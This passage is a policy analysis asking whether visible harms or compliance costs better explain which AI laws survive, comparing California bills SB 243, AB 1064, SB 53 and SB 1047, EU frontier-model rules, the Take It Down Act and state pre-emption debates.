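This looks like good evidence that visible harms produce firmer rules, though the two sets of rules also differ greatly in cost. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online knows that she is a victim, while someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program may never find out. But the high-risk duties would also fall on thousands of ordinary businesses, whereas few respectable companies make money from nudification.

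Europe's rules for the most advanced AI models help to separate the effect of a harm's visibility from the effect of a rule's cost. Their official code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that companies should manage. Hardly anyone has seen that harm, yet the rules, which apply to a handful of very rich companies, stayed on schedule. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The high-risk duties, which apply to thousands of employers and banks, should have started the same day but were delayed.

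### Do visible harms make laws last?

Rules on misuse and child protection will probably last longer than rules on loss of control. Victims of the harms they address can testify, and legislators have supported them by wider margins. In the California Assembly, 98% of members who voted backed SB 243, on companion chatbots, while 89% backed SB 53, on frontier AI. Successive proposals to pre-empt state AI laws have also exempted child safety rules, which suggests that those rules will last.

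Four Californian bills allow a fairer comparison, because the same governor decided on all of them within about a year:

| | Lighter duties for companies | Heavier duties for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm already visible | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |
| Harm mostly in the future | SB 53: signed | SB 1047: vetoed |

Newsom signed both lighter bills and vetoed both heavier ones, regardless of whether anyone had been hurt. AB 1064 failed even though parents had told legislators about their children's deaths. Four bills are a tiny sample, and "lighter" is a judgement based on their contents and on how hard companies fought them. Even so, the pattern fits Colorado, New York and the EU, where rules survived after lawmakers softened or delayed them. The Illinois audits are the best evidence against it, but they are more than a year away.

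The explanations based on visibility and cost may overlap. A company will hesitate to send a lobbyist to argue against a teenager whose classmates faked nude pictures of her, so a visible victim may weaken opposition to a bill. That would help explain why big platforms supported the Take It Down Act even though it puts real duties on them. Visible victims evidently didn't have the same effect with AB 1064.

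Whether a policy lasts also depends on its type. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order with a signature, while ending SB 53 would take a vote by California's legislature, a federal law or a court ruling. Several of the policies on loss of control were orders, while the Take It Down Act, on misuse, and SB 243, on dependence, are statutes. Simply counting the policies still in force would therefore make rules on loss of control look more fragile than they are. Statutes can be vulnerable too, as Colorado's shows.

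SB 53 is the strongest counterexample to the claim about visible harms. It deals with catastrophes that haven't occurred, yet it passed by a large majority a year after a stricter bill had failed. It has so far remained in force under a president who wants to override laws like it. New York and Illinois then passed their own versions. But SB 53 had to become mild enough for Newsom to sign, and it covers only models trained with more than a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the law could gradually stop applying to those models even if it is never repealed.

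SB 53 is also very young. On 5 December 2026 it was 432 days old and SB 243 was 418 days old. Neither had lasted as long as Biden's order, and only the Take It Down Act, at 565 days, had lasted longer. California, New York and Illinois have had Democratic governors throughout, and none of the laws has been through a long period when the public lost interest in AI.

Some of the missing tests will come in January 2027, when Newsom leaves office, the New York and Illinois laws take effect and the new Congress takes up pre-emption. Studying state bills more broadly could also provide better evidence than a few famous ones. For every state AI bill since 2023, researchers could record what harm it addressed, how much it would cost companies, whether anyone testified as a victim and what happened to it. With hundreds of bills, they could compare visible and invisible harms among bills of similar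 cost.
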